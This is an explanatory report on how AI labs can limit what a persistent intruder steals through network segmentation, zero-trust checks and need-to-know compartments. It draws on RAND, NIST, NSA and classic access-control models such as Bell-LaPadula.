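# Compartmentalization under an assumed breach: limiting what a persistent intruder can take from an AI lab

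## What does it mean to assume an intruder is already inside?

Compartmentalization means dividing an organisation's information into separate parts, each open only to the people and computer systems that need it. To "assume breach" is to design defences as if an attacker already has access to part of the system, perhaps without anyone having noticed. A security team that does this still tries to keep attackers out, but it also decides in advance how much any one break-in can expose. This matters to companies that build advanced AI systems because their research is worth stealing and some of the likely thieves are states.

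An intruder who keeps access to an AI lab's systems can learn more than a thief who breaks in once. If a thief copies everything on the lab's file servers one night in March and never comes back, the thief's information is a year old by the following March. An intruder who copies the same files that night but keeps a working login can read each month's new experiment reports, code and notes from meetings where researchers decide what to try next. After a year, that intruder knows roughly what the lab's own staff know, possibly including what the security team suspects.

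Suppose a lab has a stock of *S* secrets on the day of the compromise and a flow of *f* new ones a month. A thief who leaves that day takes *S*, while an intruder who stays *T* months takes *S* + *fT*. If the lab holds 200 secrets worth having and adds ten a month, it loses 200 to the thief and 440 to an intruder who stays two years.

A simple count understates the gap, because old secrets lose value. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who copied the lab's methods two years ago and has made no progress since would need about eight times the lab's computing power to match its performance. The eightfold figure is only an illustration, because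 the estimate describes the whole field and not one company's secrets.

Capable attackers usually seem to stay inside for a long time. RAND (2024), an earlier study on protecting AI models from theft, states that most "advanced persistent threats", the industry's name for skilled groups that maintain long-term access, go undiscovered for years. The claim is hard to check, since only discovered operations have a known length. Many of the national-security experts RAND consulted also said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

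In principle, barriers inside the organisation can keep an intruder who stays for a long time from taking much more than one who stays a single night. If every project has its own access list, a login stolen from last spring's project opens nothing in this autumn's. The intruder keeps the old project's data but must break in again to reach new work, and every attempt gives the defenders another chance to notice. The scheme fails if the compromised person keeps joining new projects. It also fails if the intruder controls an administrative system that many compartments share, such as the backup store that copies every project.

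### How one break-in spreads

A small lab might have a dozen laptops, a file server for research notes, a build server that turns source code into programs, a store for trained models and an identity server that checks everyone's password. A researcher opens a fake invoice that gives an attacker control of her laptop. This laptop is the attacker's foothold, which means the first account or machine an intruder controls.

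A technician is logged in to the same laptop to fix a fault, and the machine holds a hash, or scrambled form, of his password in memory. The attacker copies the hash and presents it to other machines, which accept it in place of the password. This technique is called pass-the-hash. The technician's account has administrator rights everywhere, so the attacker goes on to the file server, the build server and finally the identity server. Moving from one compromised account or machine to others inside the same organisation is called lateral movement. Microsoft describes much the same sequence on real Windows networks, where intruders take credentials from one computer's memory and use them to obtain those of more privileged accounts, until they reach sensitive data or the database of all accounts.

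The blast radius of an account, machine or person is everything exposed when it is compromised. Here, the blast radius of one laptop is the whole lab.

Now suppose the lab applies least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. The researcher's account opens only her own project's folder. The technician gets a separate account for repairing laptops that can't log in to the servers. The build server can read code but not trained models. An attacker who gets in through the same false invoice now gets only one project's notes. But the stolen repair account still opens the other eleven laptops, and through them their users' projects, unless the lab also gives each laptop its own administrator password. Changes to the laptops also don't reduce the blast radius of the identity server, because whoever controls it can log in as anyone.

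### What an AI developer has to lose

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run it. They form a file, terabytes in size for a leading model, which a lab can keep on a few guarded servers. RAND called them the "crown jewels" because they combine the results of all the data, computing and research in one object. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while RAND estimated that the computing to run such a model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

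An algorithmic insight is a technique or design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper to train or run. Insights range in length from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code. Participants in a 2025 workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues pointed out that compact ideas, such as the attention mechanism behind today's language models, are among the most valuable and could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Unlike a stolen weight file, which is useful at once, a stolen insight needs someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but it then improves every later model that person trains. The RAND team gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of tuning a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole it before publication would have gained a lasting advantage in building models,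 but not a working model.

Source code often contains the insights in written form, and an attacker can also use it to learn how the lab's systems fit together. Training data is bulky, and much of it isn't exclusive to the lab, because developers scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. Plans, such as which experiments failed and what the lab will train next, are short, spread through conversation and go out of date quickly.

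A lab produces new model weights only occasionally, so a thief who copies a new model has most of the weights worth taking until the next one. Insights, code and plans change from week to week, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights give an edge for only weeks while others stay valuable for years. An intruder who stays gains most from insights, code and plans, which are also the hardest assets to keep in one place.

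### Where the idea came from

The reasoning is older than the slogans. In 1975 two computer scientists, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, considered machines that many users shared. Test attacks on a large number of such systems had all succeeded in getting at other people's information. Since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, they offered eight design principles meant to make flaws fewer and less serious. Three of them matter most for compartments:

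- Least privilege: every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", which limits the damage from an accident or error. They gave the military's need-to-know rule as an instance.
- Complete mediation: the system must check every access to every object for authority.
- Least common mechanism: designers should minimise the machinery that all users share, because each shared part is "a potential information path between users".

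Company networks developed differently, usually with a firewall between a trusted internal network and the internet and few checks behind it. The Jericho Forum, whose participants included large organisations such as Airbus, BP and Rolls-Royce, criticised this model in its *Visioning White Paper* of February 2005. Bleech (2005) wrote there that security organised as "a series of concentric walls or layers" around a private network would have to change, perhaps radically. The motive was mostly commercial. Members wanted to outsource work, connect suppliers and use the cheap public internet, and the existing security design made this harder. By May 2007 the Jericho Forum had a list of "commandments", which held that individual systems and data would need their own protection because "central protection is decreasing in effectiveness". One commandment also put administrators under independent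 control, since otherwise the weakest link in the chain of trust would always be at the top, as the identity server is in the example above.

The term "zero trust" dates from 14 September 2010, when the analyst John Kindervag published a report for the research firm Forrester. *15 Years of Zero Trust* (ISC2, 2025) gives the same origin. *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) compared the standard corporate network to an M&M, hard on the outside and soft inside. It proposed that security teams stop distinguishing between trusted and untrusted networks and assume that "all network traffic is untrusted". Kindervag asked them to secure access to every resource wherever the request came from, enforce least privilege strictly, and inspect and log all traffic. Zero trust now means an architecture that checks every access request on identity, device and context, and grants no access just because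 a request comes from inside the network. The US standards institute NIST later developed the architecture in detail.

Kindervag had patient intruders in mind. He wrote that attackers had become "low and slow", collecting information over weeks, months or years. His main case was Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a firm that supplied software to the American credit bureaus and so had the passwords of the bureaus' clients. A crime ring offered him $60 for each credit report. Cummings left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had programmed let his partners keep downloading reports until 2002, when Ford's credit arm noticed odd charges on its bills. The ring stole about 30,000 identities and at least $2.7 million. In this report's terms, the passwords were a modest stock, and the new credit reports downloaded over those two years were the flow.

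Three months after Kindervag's report, Debora Plunkett, head of the Information Assurance Directorate at the US National Security Agency (NSA), publicly took the same view. She said the agency, which protects the government's most sensitive networks, had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in", and that the most sophisticated ones would go unnoticed, Fox News reported. eWeek dates her remarks to 16 December. Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, observed the next day that good security design had always allowed for breaches. A security blog built around the phrase "assume breach" was already running in June 2008.

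Microsoft did much to spread the phrase among companies. In July 2014, its *Mitigating Pass-the-Hash (PtH) Attacks and Other Credential Theft, Version 1 and 2* (2014) encouraged customers to assume that a breach had already occurred, and Matt Thomlinson, a Microsoft vice president, wrote in it that prevention was not enough. That November, Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (2014) introduced the public to an "Assume Breach strategy" for its cloud services, using practices that Microsoft said had been in place "for many years". A red team of Microsoft staff attacks the live systems while a blue team tries to catch it. According to iTnews' *At Microsoft, red and blue hacker teams battle to control infrastructure*, John Walton, who managed security for Office 365, told a conference that the aim was to detect breaches and recover from them faster, and that a team that took months or years to recover had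 failed. Shinder (2016), in *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*, suggested that customers consider the same shift of resources from prevention to detection and response.

Microsoft emphasizes a fast blue team, which can stop the flow of data by removing the intruder, but only if it detects the intruder. Plunkett expected the best attackers to go undetected. Against them, the defender has to rely on limits such as compartments, which hold even if no one raises an alarm. NSA's current *Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines* combines the two approaches. It assumes that a breach "is inevitable or has likely already occurred" and calls for both constant monitoring and access controls granular enough to contain the damage automatically.

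### How capable is the intruder?

How much this helps depends on who the intruder is. In 2024, RAND drew up a scale of attackers by operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and a matching scale of defences by security level (SL1 to SL5). Each OC level covers operations up to roughly the size given here.

| Attacker | People, time and budget for one operation | Who operates at this level | Matching defence |
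|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 can likely thwart these attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 can likely thwart most of them |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 can likely thwart them |
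| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most |

Besides having more money and staff, OC4 and OC5 operations can draw on state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a government could target an AI company with one even if the company isn't its top priority.

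The levels rest on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, who agreed far more about the weaker attackers than about OC4 and OC5, and it describes the categories as thresholds on a continuum. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the attacker scale and wrote a separate set of defences for algorithmic insights, ISL1 to ISL5. Both sets of defences are graded by their chance of stopping an operation, not by how much an attacker takes after getting through or for how long. Compartments are supposed to limit both the amount and the duration when an intruder is persistent.

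RAND placed insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a ten-person criminal team, although the two sets of defenses only partly overlap. A senior researcher who decides to steal has far less money and hacking skill than such a team, but already has a valid login and is on several access lists.

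## How do network segments and zero-trust checks confine an intruder?

The small lab in the earlier example has sixteen machines, made up of twelve laptops and the notes, build, model and identity servers. On a flat network, any machine can open a connection to any other, which gives 16 × 15 = 240 possible connections. An intruder on one laptop can try to reach all fifteen other machines. Segmentation divides the network into parts and controls the traffic between them, which removes most of those connections.

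### From a flat network to single workloads

The simplest division puts the laptops in one zone and the servers in another, with a firewall between them. The firewall blocks any connection that its rules on source, destination and type of traffic don't allow. It can stop most laptops from reaching the model store and stop the servers from opening connections to laptops. But 132 of the 240 possible connections run from one laptop to another and never pass through the firewall, so the technician's stolen repair account is as useful as before.

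NSA's *Network and Environment Pillar*, part of its 2026 guidelines for the US defence department, calls dividing a network into large zones like these macro-segmentation. Microsegmentation goes further and puts a barrier around each workload, such as a single application or server. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the NIST publication on which NSA's guidelines build, describes two ways to do this. A company can place a gateway in front of each resource or small group of resources, or run a software firewall on each machine.

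Suppose the lab now lets each laptop reach only the notes server, the build server and the identity server. One engineer's laptop may also reach the model store, and the other three servers may reach the identity server. That leaves 40 of the 240 connections, none of them between laptops.

The number of permitted connections is only a rough guide to the blast radius, because an intruder can chain them together. For example, an ordinary laptop can't connect to the model store, but an intruder who takes over the notes server can plant a file there for the model engineer to open, and so get onto the one laptop that can.

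Before writing the rules, the security team needs to know which connections people use. NSA recommends mapping the traffic, approving the flows that the work requires and denying everything else by default. Mapping can expose an intruder, since unexplained connections stand out. But a team that assumes a breach must also assume that some of the mapped traffic is the intruder's, and a careless team may approve those connections too.

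NSA illustrates microsegmentation with a hypothetical example. An employee of a partner organisation downloads a software package containing ransomware, which then tries to spread through a shared research environment. Firewalls on each machine block it, the data store accepts connections only from approved applications, and an automatic rule change isolates the infected system within seconds. The example favours microsegmentation because ransomware tries many connections quickly, whereas a patient intruder can keep to connections that the rules permit.

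### What NIST means by zero trust

A segment boundary controls which machines can communicate, regardless of who is using them. Rose and colleagues compare the usual arrangement to an airport, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint mixes freely in the boarding area, which they call an implicit trust zone. A checkpoint can't enforce rules beyond it, so they recommend moving the checks as close to each resource as possible and minimizing the trusted area behind them.

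They define zero trust through seven tenets:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
2. The organisation secures all communication, including traffic on its own network.
3. The system grants access to one resource for one session, with the least privilege the task needs. Access to one resource doesn't automatically bring access to another.
4. A dynamic policy determines access from the user's identity, the application, the state of the device and circumstances such as time and past behaviour.
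5. The organisation monitors the condition of all its devices and trusts none of them inherently.
6. The system checks identity and permission before it allows access, and keeps checking during the session.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its devices, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve security.

Rose and colleagues present these tenets as an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. Under the third tenet, they also allow the check on a user to have taken place "sometime recently" instead of immediately before the session. In practice, "checking every request" can therefore mean checking at login and again at intervals, which leaves gaps that an intruder can use.

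Three pieces of software apply the tenets. The policy engine decides whether to grant a request. The policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the connection. The policy enforcement point, often a gateway in front of the resource, lets the traffic through or blocks it. The three exchange instructions on a control plane, a channel that ordinary laptops and servers can't reach directly. The organisation's work traffic travels separately, on the data plane.

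### One request, step by step

Suppose an engineer wants to open a restricted code repository from her company laptop. Her lab uses a design that Rose and colleagues describe, with a small connection program on each laptop and a gateway in front of each resource.

1. **Request.** The program on her laptop forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. She can't go straight to the repository, because it communicates only with its gateway.
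2. **Identity.** She proves who she is with a password and a second factor, such as a physical security key.
3. **Device.** The policy engine compares the laptop with a database of company machines. It checks that the company issued this one, that its software is up to date and that nobody has tampered with approved programs.
4. **Permission.** The policy engine looks up whether she has access to this repository, and whether she may change the code or only read it.
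5. **Context.** It considers the time, her location, her recent behaviour and any reports of current attacks.
6. **Decision.** The policy engine grants or refuses the request and logs the result. If it grants access, the policy administrator issues a credential for this session and sets up an encrypted channel between the laptop and the gateway.
7. **Re-checking.** The system repeats some of the checks while she works. It closes the channel when she finishes, when the session times out, when she fails to prove her identity again or when a security alert arrives.

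*Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025), NIST's later practical guide, adds checks on the server that holds the repository. The server must prove its identity and pass a health check when it first comes online and periodically afterwards.

The policy engine can combine the results in two ways. A criteria-based rule requires the engineer to meet every condition. A score-based rule gives each source of information a value *x* and a weight *w*, and grants access if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ* exceeds the repository's threshold. Rose and colleagues favour the score-based rule because it adapts faster to changing circumstances. Depending on the weights, however, a good result on one check can make up for a bad one on another, so a familiar location might offset an unpatched laptop.

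An intruder with a stolen password still needs the second factor and a company laptop to pass a zero-trust check. The password still works on any older system that accepts it alone, and Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run old and new designs side by side indefinitely.

A stolen session token is more useful to an intruder. The token is the credential from step 6, which the engineer's software presents so that she doesn't have to log in again for every action. An intruder who copies it skips the identity check, because the engineer has already passed it, and can use the repository with her rights until the token expires or someone revokes it. It shouldn't open other repositories. A token from a single sign-on service is much more useful to an intruder, because the service confirms a user's identity to many systems. If the lab ties each token to a cryptographic key that never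 leaves the laptop, a copied token won't work on another machine.

A hijacked laptop is the most valuable of the three to an intruder. The intruder waits for the engineer to log in and then works through her session, with a valid password and second factor on a company machine. The laptop fails the device check only if the monitoring software notices the compromise. The intruder can read whatever the engineer can, including any repository she later joins. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a human resources employee's credentials and company machine may still be able to open the employee database.

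The context check is supposed to catch this kind of misuse. In another example from Rose and colleagues, an employee normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day, and the system may raise an alert when the number suddenly passes 100. An intruder who took 25 extra records a day would bring the daily total to about 50 and collect 6,250 records in 250 working days. Rose and colleagues suggest that checks on past behaviour can counter an attacker who stays close to a user's normal pattern, but an alarm set at 100 wouldn't catch this one. Zero trust confines the intruder to the employee's permissions, so the loss depends on how narrow those are.

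### Limits on time, approval and outbound traffic

Segmentation makes it harder to move from one part of the network to another, and blocked attempts can reveal an intruder. It doesn't shorten an intruder's stay in a segment they have already reached. Labs can add controls on time, approval and the route out.

Just-in-time access gives people elevated rights on request and removes them when the task or the time limit ends. NSA suggests it for both staff and software. It mainly shortens the time those rights exist, so an administrator who needs full rights for two hours a week has them about 1 per cent of the time. That helps a great deal against a thief who steals the login at a random moment and uses it at once. But an intruder who stays on the administrator's laptop can wait for the two hours or file a request in the administrator's name. The request leaves a record that defenders can compare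 with the work the administrator was doing, which makes the intruder somewhat easier to detect.

Shorter sessions also limit how long an intruder has access, mostly when the intruder holds a copied token. A token stolen at a random moment works for another four hours on average if sessions last eight hours, and for fifteen minutes if they last thirty minutes. An intruder on a hijacked laptop gets a new token every time the user logs in, so shorter sessions barely affect them. Rose and colleagues warn that constant requests to log in again make systems hard for staff to use.

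The system can also reduce someone's rights during a session. In a scenario from NSA's *User Pillar*, an administrator appears to log in from an unknown device in an unusual place. The system cuts the account to read-only access on critical systems and alerts the security team, which finds that the login is fraudulent and revokes all access. This shortens the intrusion and would prevent sabotage, but an intruder could still use read-only access to copy secrets until the security team acts.

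Two-person approval makes it harder for an intruder to cross between segments. NSA's guidelines call for the broader principle of separation of duties, under which no one role holds conflicting responsibilities. Two-person approval applies this principle to a single action by requiring a second employee to agree before a requested action happens. An intruder who controls one account then has to compromise or deceive a second person, who may find the request odd and report it. The control suits rare actions, such as changing an access policy or copying model weights, because people who have to approve dozens of requests a day are likely to stop reading them.

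Limits on outbound traffic make it harder for an intruder to move data from the lab to the internet. NSA recommends allowing only approved patterns of traffic and monitoring connections in both directions, which also makes it easier to spot a server that suddenly contacts an unfamiliar address. How much a limit helps depends on the size of what the intruder wants. Under a cap of ten gigabytes a day, a two-terabyte file of model weights would take 200 days to leave, while a page of notes on a training method would leave almost instantly. Encryption makes monitoring harder. Rose and colleagues note that monitoring tools may be unable to read some, and possibly most, of a network's traffic, and then have to rely on details such as each message's source and destination.

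### What NIST and NSA have put into practice

Borchert and colleagues worked with 24 technology companies to build 19 example systems from commercial products. The first three relied on identity checks for resources on a company's own premises, and the next three added cloud services. The other 13 used further methods of controlling the network, and six of those included microsegmentation. NIST publishes instructions detailed enough for a company's staff to copy all or part of a system.

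The examples show that products from different suppliers can work together to enforce these rules. They are weaker evidence about how hard the rules are to introduce in a working company, or whether a skilled intruder could get around them. Answering the second question requires attack tests. Borchert and colleagues started with a clean laboratory and installed everything themselves, so they already knew what was on the network. They acknowledge that many organisations lack an adequate inventory of their systems, a reliable digital record of each employee's role, and a clear picture of which systems communicate. Without that information, a company can't work out the least access each task requires.

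NSA puts the same work first. Its *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) describes 152 activities from the defence department's zero-trust strategy, 91 of which make up the "target level". A discovery phase of 14 activities collects information about users, devices, applications and data. The next two phases, with 36 and 41 activities, introduce controls such as periodic re-authentication, denial of unknown users by default and microsegmentation. The remaining 61 activities belong to an advanced level, for which NSA (2026) had not yet published guidelines when it put the others on an interactive website in May. The department plans to have zero trust fully in place by fiscal year 2027, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Unveils Zero Trust Implementation Guidance*. Defence agencies are therefore still building much of this.

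### The systems that every segment shares

All of these controls depend on a few central systems. In the sixteen-machine lab, 15 of the 40 remaining connections lead to the identity server. Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles, complete mediation and least common mechanism, conflict here because the easiest way to check every access is to have everyone share a single checker.

Zero trust adds the policy engine and the policy administrator to the lab's shared administrative systems. An intruder who can change the policy engine's rules can add a compromised account to the restricted repository's access list. The gateway will then let the account in because it has permission. Rose and colleagues list this kind of attack first among the threats to a zero-trust architecture, and note that a compromised policy administrator could also grant access to resources that should be off limits.

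Other shared systems give an intruder similar reach. An intruder who controls the identity server can create accounts or replace someone's second factor. Control of the system that manages company laptops lets them register their own laptop as healthy or install software on everyone else's. Through a build pipeline, they can send code into many segments. Even read access can help, because, as Rose and colleagues point out, the tool used to write access policies shows an attacker which accounts are most worth compromising, and stored monitoring data can reveal how the network is structured.

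Microsegmentation tends to increase this dependence. A company with thousands of workloads can't easily maintain the rules for each one by hand, so it uses central controllers to set them. Industrial Cyber's *NSA rolls out details on advancing zero trust maturity throughout the network* describes how one control server can direct traffic and enforce a uniform policy across a network. NSA's 2026 guidelines recommend a cluster of controllers "to avoid a single point of compromise", with strict checks on who can use them. A cluster keeps the network running if one controller fails, but if every controller accepts the same administrator's login, an intruder with that login still controls them all.

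The identity check and the device check can share a weakness. In one NIST build, Microsoft products store the identities, manage the laptops and make the access decisions. Using one vendor makes the products easier to connect, but if one administrator account has full rights over all of them, an intruder who steals it can arrange to pass every check on the engineer's request.

Some of the remedies apply the controls already described to the administrators. Rose and colleagues recommend separating the control plane from ordinary traffic, logging and auditing every change to the policy components, and restricting the most sensitive tools to dedicated administrator accounts. Two-person approval for policy changes would stop one stolen account from rewriting the rules. The logs need to be stored where the same administrators can't alter them.

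Software with administrator rights needs the same care. In 2020, Rose and colleagues warned that automated security programs might log in with a simple key where a person would need a second factor, and that an attacker might trick such a program into granting access. Companies also often keep emergency accounts that bypass the normal checks, because nobody can open a new connection if the policy administrator fails. An intruder can look for those accounts too.

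To survive the loss of the main identity server, a lab's most sensitive segment needs its own identity server, administrators and backups. This takes money and staff time. The separation fails if the lab later takes a shortcut, such as letting one administrator manage both sides from the same laptop.

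## How do need-to-know compartments work?

A policy engine can enforce an access list, but people have to decide who goes on it. To decide this for its secrets, the US government first grades information by how much harm its release would do. It then puts especially sensitive information at any grade into compartments, each with its own access list.

### Levels and lists

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives oversees, sets out three classification levels. Officials mark information Confidential if they could reasonably expect its unauthorised release to damage national security, Secret if they could expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they could expect "exceptionally grave" damage. A Top Secret clearance also covers the two lower levels.

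To read a classified document, a person must have a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know, which means that a lawful government task requires that specific information. For ordinary classified material, whoever holds the document usually judges need to know, and a busy colleague can easily get it wrong. A 1989 Defense Department pamphlet, republished by the document archive The Black Vault, made each holder responsible for confirming the identity, clearance and need to know of anyone who asked.

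A compartment replaces a colleague's judgement about who needs to know with a formal access list. Intelligence agencies use compartments for sensitive compartmented information (SCI). *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2013), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), defines SCI as intelligence that concerns or derives from sources, methods or analytical processes and must stay inside formal access control systems.

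Special access programs do a similar job for other secrets, such as weapons projects. Under Executive Order 13526, only the president and a few senior officials can create one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its classification level can't protect it. They must also keep the access list reasonably small, review each program every year and hold the number of programs to "an absolute minimum".

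Each compartment has a codeword or other identifier, which staff print on its documents next to the classification level. The codeword is usually an arbitrary name, so that the marking doesn't reveal the subject. For example, a document marked Top Secret with the invented codeword HERON is open only to people who have a Top Secret clearance and are on HERON's access list.

### Joining and leaving a compartment

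Suppose HERON is a special access program that needs another engineer. Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025), someone already in HERON has to nominate a candidate and explain in writing why she needs access. She fills in a questionnaire, security staff check her clearance and her need to know, and a designated official approves or refuses the request. She then signs an agreement and attends a briefing on what HERON's critical information is and how to protect it. Staff call this being "read in". The department can also cap a program's size by tying access to a fixed number of posts.

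She is "read out" when she no longer needs access, or if she goes elsewhere for more than 180 days and has no need to know there. She hands back all HERON material, and security staff update the database. An intruder who controls her account then gets none of HERON's new work, if someone has removed her access.

The rules also require staff to store and discuss SCI only in accredited facilities, which must meet the uniform physical and technical requirements in ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*. Special access programs have similar facilities. If several programs share a facility and some of the staff belong to only one program, the Department of Defense requires separate areas inside it. When people meet in an SCI facility to talk about special access programs, everyone in the room must have access to every program under discussion, and people outside must not be able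 to overhear.

### The rule for computers

A shared computer puts everyone in the same room, in effect. Some sites bought separate machines for highly classified work despite the cost, according to Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, looked for a rule that would let people with different clearances use one machine safely. In their model a subject *s* is a running program that acts for a user, and an object *o* is usually a file. Each has a level *L* and a set of compartments *C*. The subject may read the object only if

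*L*(*s*) ≥ *L*(*o*) and *C*(*s*) ⊇ *C*(*o*).

The second condition means that the subject must have every compartment in the object's set. With two levels, Secret and Top Secret, and two compartments, HERON and QUARTZ, there are 2 × 4 = 8 possible labels, because a file at either level can belong to neither compartment, only HERON, only QUARTZ, or both. The table shows who can read files with four of these labels.

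| Reader | Secret, no compartment | Secret, HERON | Top Secret, HERON | Secret, HERON and QUARTZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer: Top Secret, HERON | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, lacks QUARTZ |
| Analyst: Secret, HERON and QUARTZ | Yes | Yes | No, level too low | Yes |
| Deputy director: Top Secret, no compartments | Yes | No | No | No |

The deputy director outranks the engineer and the analyst but can read the least. The engineer and the analyst can each read something the other can't, so neither has strictly more access.

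The read rule alone doesn't stop the engineer from copying a Top Secret HERON file into a Secret HERON file, where the analyst could read it. Bell and LaPadula pointed out a version of this problem in 1973, and their 1976 model includes a rule on writing, the *-property (pronounced "star property"). McLean summarised the rule in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985). Each subject works at a current label that can't exceed the user's clearance. It can add to a file without reading it only if the file's label is at least as high as its own and includes all the subject's compartments. To both read and change a file, the subject must have exactly the same label as the file.

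The engineer, working at Top Secret HERON, can therefore add to a file marked Top Secret HERON and QUARTZ, although she can't read it. She can't add to a Secret HERON file or to a Top Secret file outside HERON. To write a Secret HERON memo, she has to open a session at that label, and she can't read the Top Secret file during that session.

The write rule applies even to someone the government already trusts with the information because she can't vouch for her software. According to Cryptosmith, ordinary operating systems couldn't stop a less-cleared user from tricking a Top Secret user with a Trojan horse, a program that secretly does something its user wouldn't have chosen. Suppose the analyst gives the engineer a useful spreadsheet tool that also copies every file she opens into a Secret HERON folder. The tool runs with her rights, so the computer allows every read, but the write rule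 blocks the copying. The rule is an early case of assuming a breach, applied to a single program, and it would similarly hamper an intruder who had taken over one of her programs and wanted to move files to a less protected area.

Some programs have to break the write rule, for example to release a declassified version of a document, so the 1976 model exempts them as "trusted subjects". Whoever controls one can move information to a lower level, which makes these programs as valuable to an intruder as an identity server. Sandhu also notes in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* that rules of this kind don't cover covert channels, which are signals sent through something other than a file. For example, a program in a Top Secret session could alternately load and idle the processor while a program in a Secret session timed the slowdowns and read them as ones and zeros.

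Bell and LaPadula also proved that a system that starts secure and makes only permitted changes stays secure, a result known as the "basic security theorem". McLean proved the same theorem after replacing their write rule with roughly its reverse, which lets secrets flow into unclassified files. The proof therefore shows only that a system keeps to its definition of security, which may be a bad one.

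In 1973 Bell and LaPadula also proved that the system remains secure, by their definition, if users gain access to more compartments while it runs. This result matters more for an intruder who stays. An employee who joins program after program and never leaves any breaks no rule. Bell and LaPadula had not yet published their work on removing access, which they expected to raise "severe questions" about whether the resulting system would be workable.

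### Where the rule stops helping

Some people need access to many compartments to do their jobs. The Department of Defense can grant access to a "portfolio" of two or more programs, usually grouped by topic or mission. The department also counts the security staff who support a program's computers against its quota of posts. The rule on meetings creates more demand for broad access, because a question that spans four programs can only go to people with access to all four.

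Suppose an organisation has ten programs with 20 secrets each. If an intruder takes over the account of an engineer in one program, 20 secrets are exposed. The account of a manager who oversees eight programs exposes 160, and the account of an administrator of a server that holds all ten, a job like Edward Snowden's at the NSA, may expose 200. These numbers depend on how the organisation designs its jobs, and the read rule can't reduce them because the manager and the administrator are on the access lists.

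The rule is also applied to one file at a time, so it misses aggregation, in which harmless pieces together reveal a secret. For example, a travel claim might show naval engineers visiting a certain shipyard every month, a purchase order might show the yard buying sound-absorbing tiles, and a job advertisement might be for an expert on quiet propellers. Each document is unclassified, but together they suggest a new submarine. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify a "compilation" of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the separate items don't and that connection meets the usual standard for classification. This protects a file in which someone has already put the pieces together, but it does little to stop an intruder from collecting them from three different places.

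An intruder who stays longer also gains more from aggregation. Someone who collects ten harmless items a month has 120 after a year and 240 after two, which make 7,140 and 28,680 possible pairs. Nearly all the pairs will be worthless, but doubling the time gives about four times as many chances of a revealing match, which the earlier count of *S* + *fT* secrets omits. No reviewer could check every combination in advance, but compartments help to the extent that they keep related items away from the same account.

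Finally, people remember things and talk. Executive Order 13526 covers "any knowledge that can be communicated", on paper or not, but a computer can control only what is stored on it. Bell and LaPadula described the computer as "only part of a total system". Nita-Rotaru's lecture slides on access control give a simple example, in which A may read something that B may not, and A tells B. The engineer who leaves HERON for QUARTZ still knows what she learned there. Her agreement forbids her to discuss it, and the secure rooms make careless talk less likely, but both depend on her cooperation. An unrecorded conversation leaves no file for an outside hacker to copy, but this gives no protection against a disloyal employee.

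### Need to know and need to share

The best-known criticism of compartments came from the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report. It found that the greatest obstacle to analysis using all available sources was human or systemic resistance to sharing information. The NSA had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers, in January 2000, but the agency hadn't distributed it and nobody asked for it. In other cases, agencies sent information only through a compartmented channel or refused requests for it.

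The Commission objected to need to know because the rule requires someone to predict who will find a piece of information useful. An analyst won't know to ask for a report if the only clue that it matters is in the report itself. The rule also depends on the assumption that accidental disclosure would do more harm than wider sharing would do good. "Those Cold War assumptions are no longer appropriate," the commissioners wrote. They also blamed incentives, since officials could be punished for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. They wanted agencies to stop treating information as their own property and accept a duty to make it available.

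Defenders of need to know argue that disclosure does harm and that each extra reader is another person whom a foreign service can recruit, deceive or hack. If a report exposes an informant, a later correction can't undo the damage. In Executive Order 13526, Obama wrote that national defence has always required some information to stay confidential, to protect citizens, democratic institutions, homeland security and dealings with other countries. The order requires agencies to prevent "unnecessary access" and to establish that a person needs access before they begin the clearance process. ODNI's view of protecting intelligence covers the intelligence agencies' people and capabilities as well as the information.

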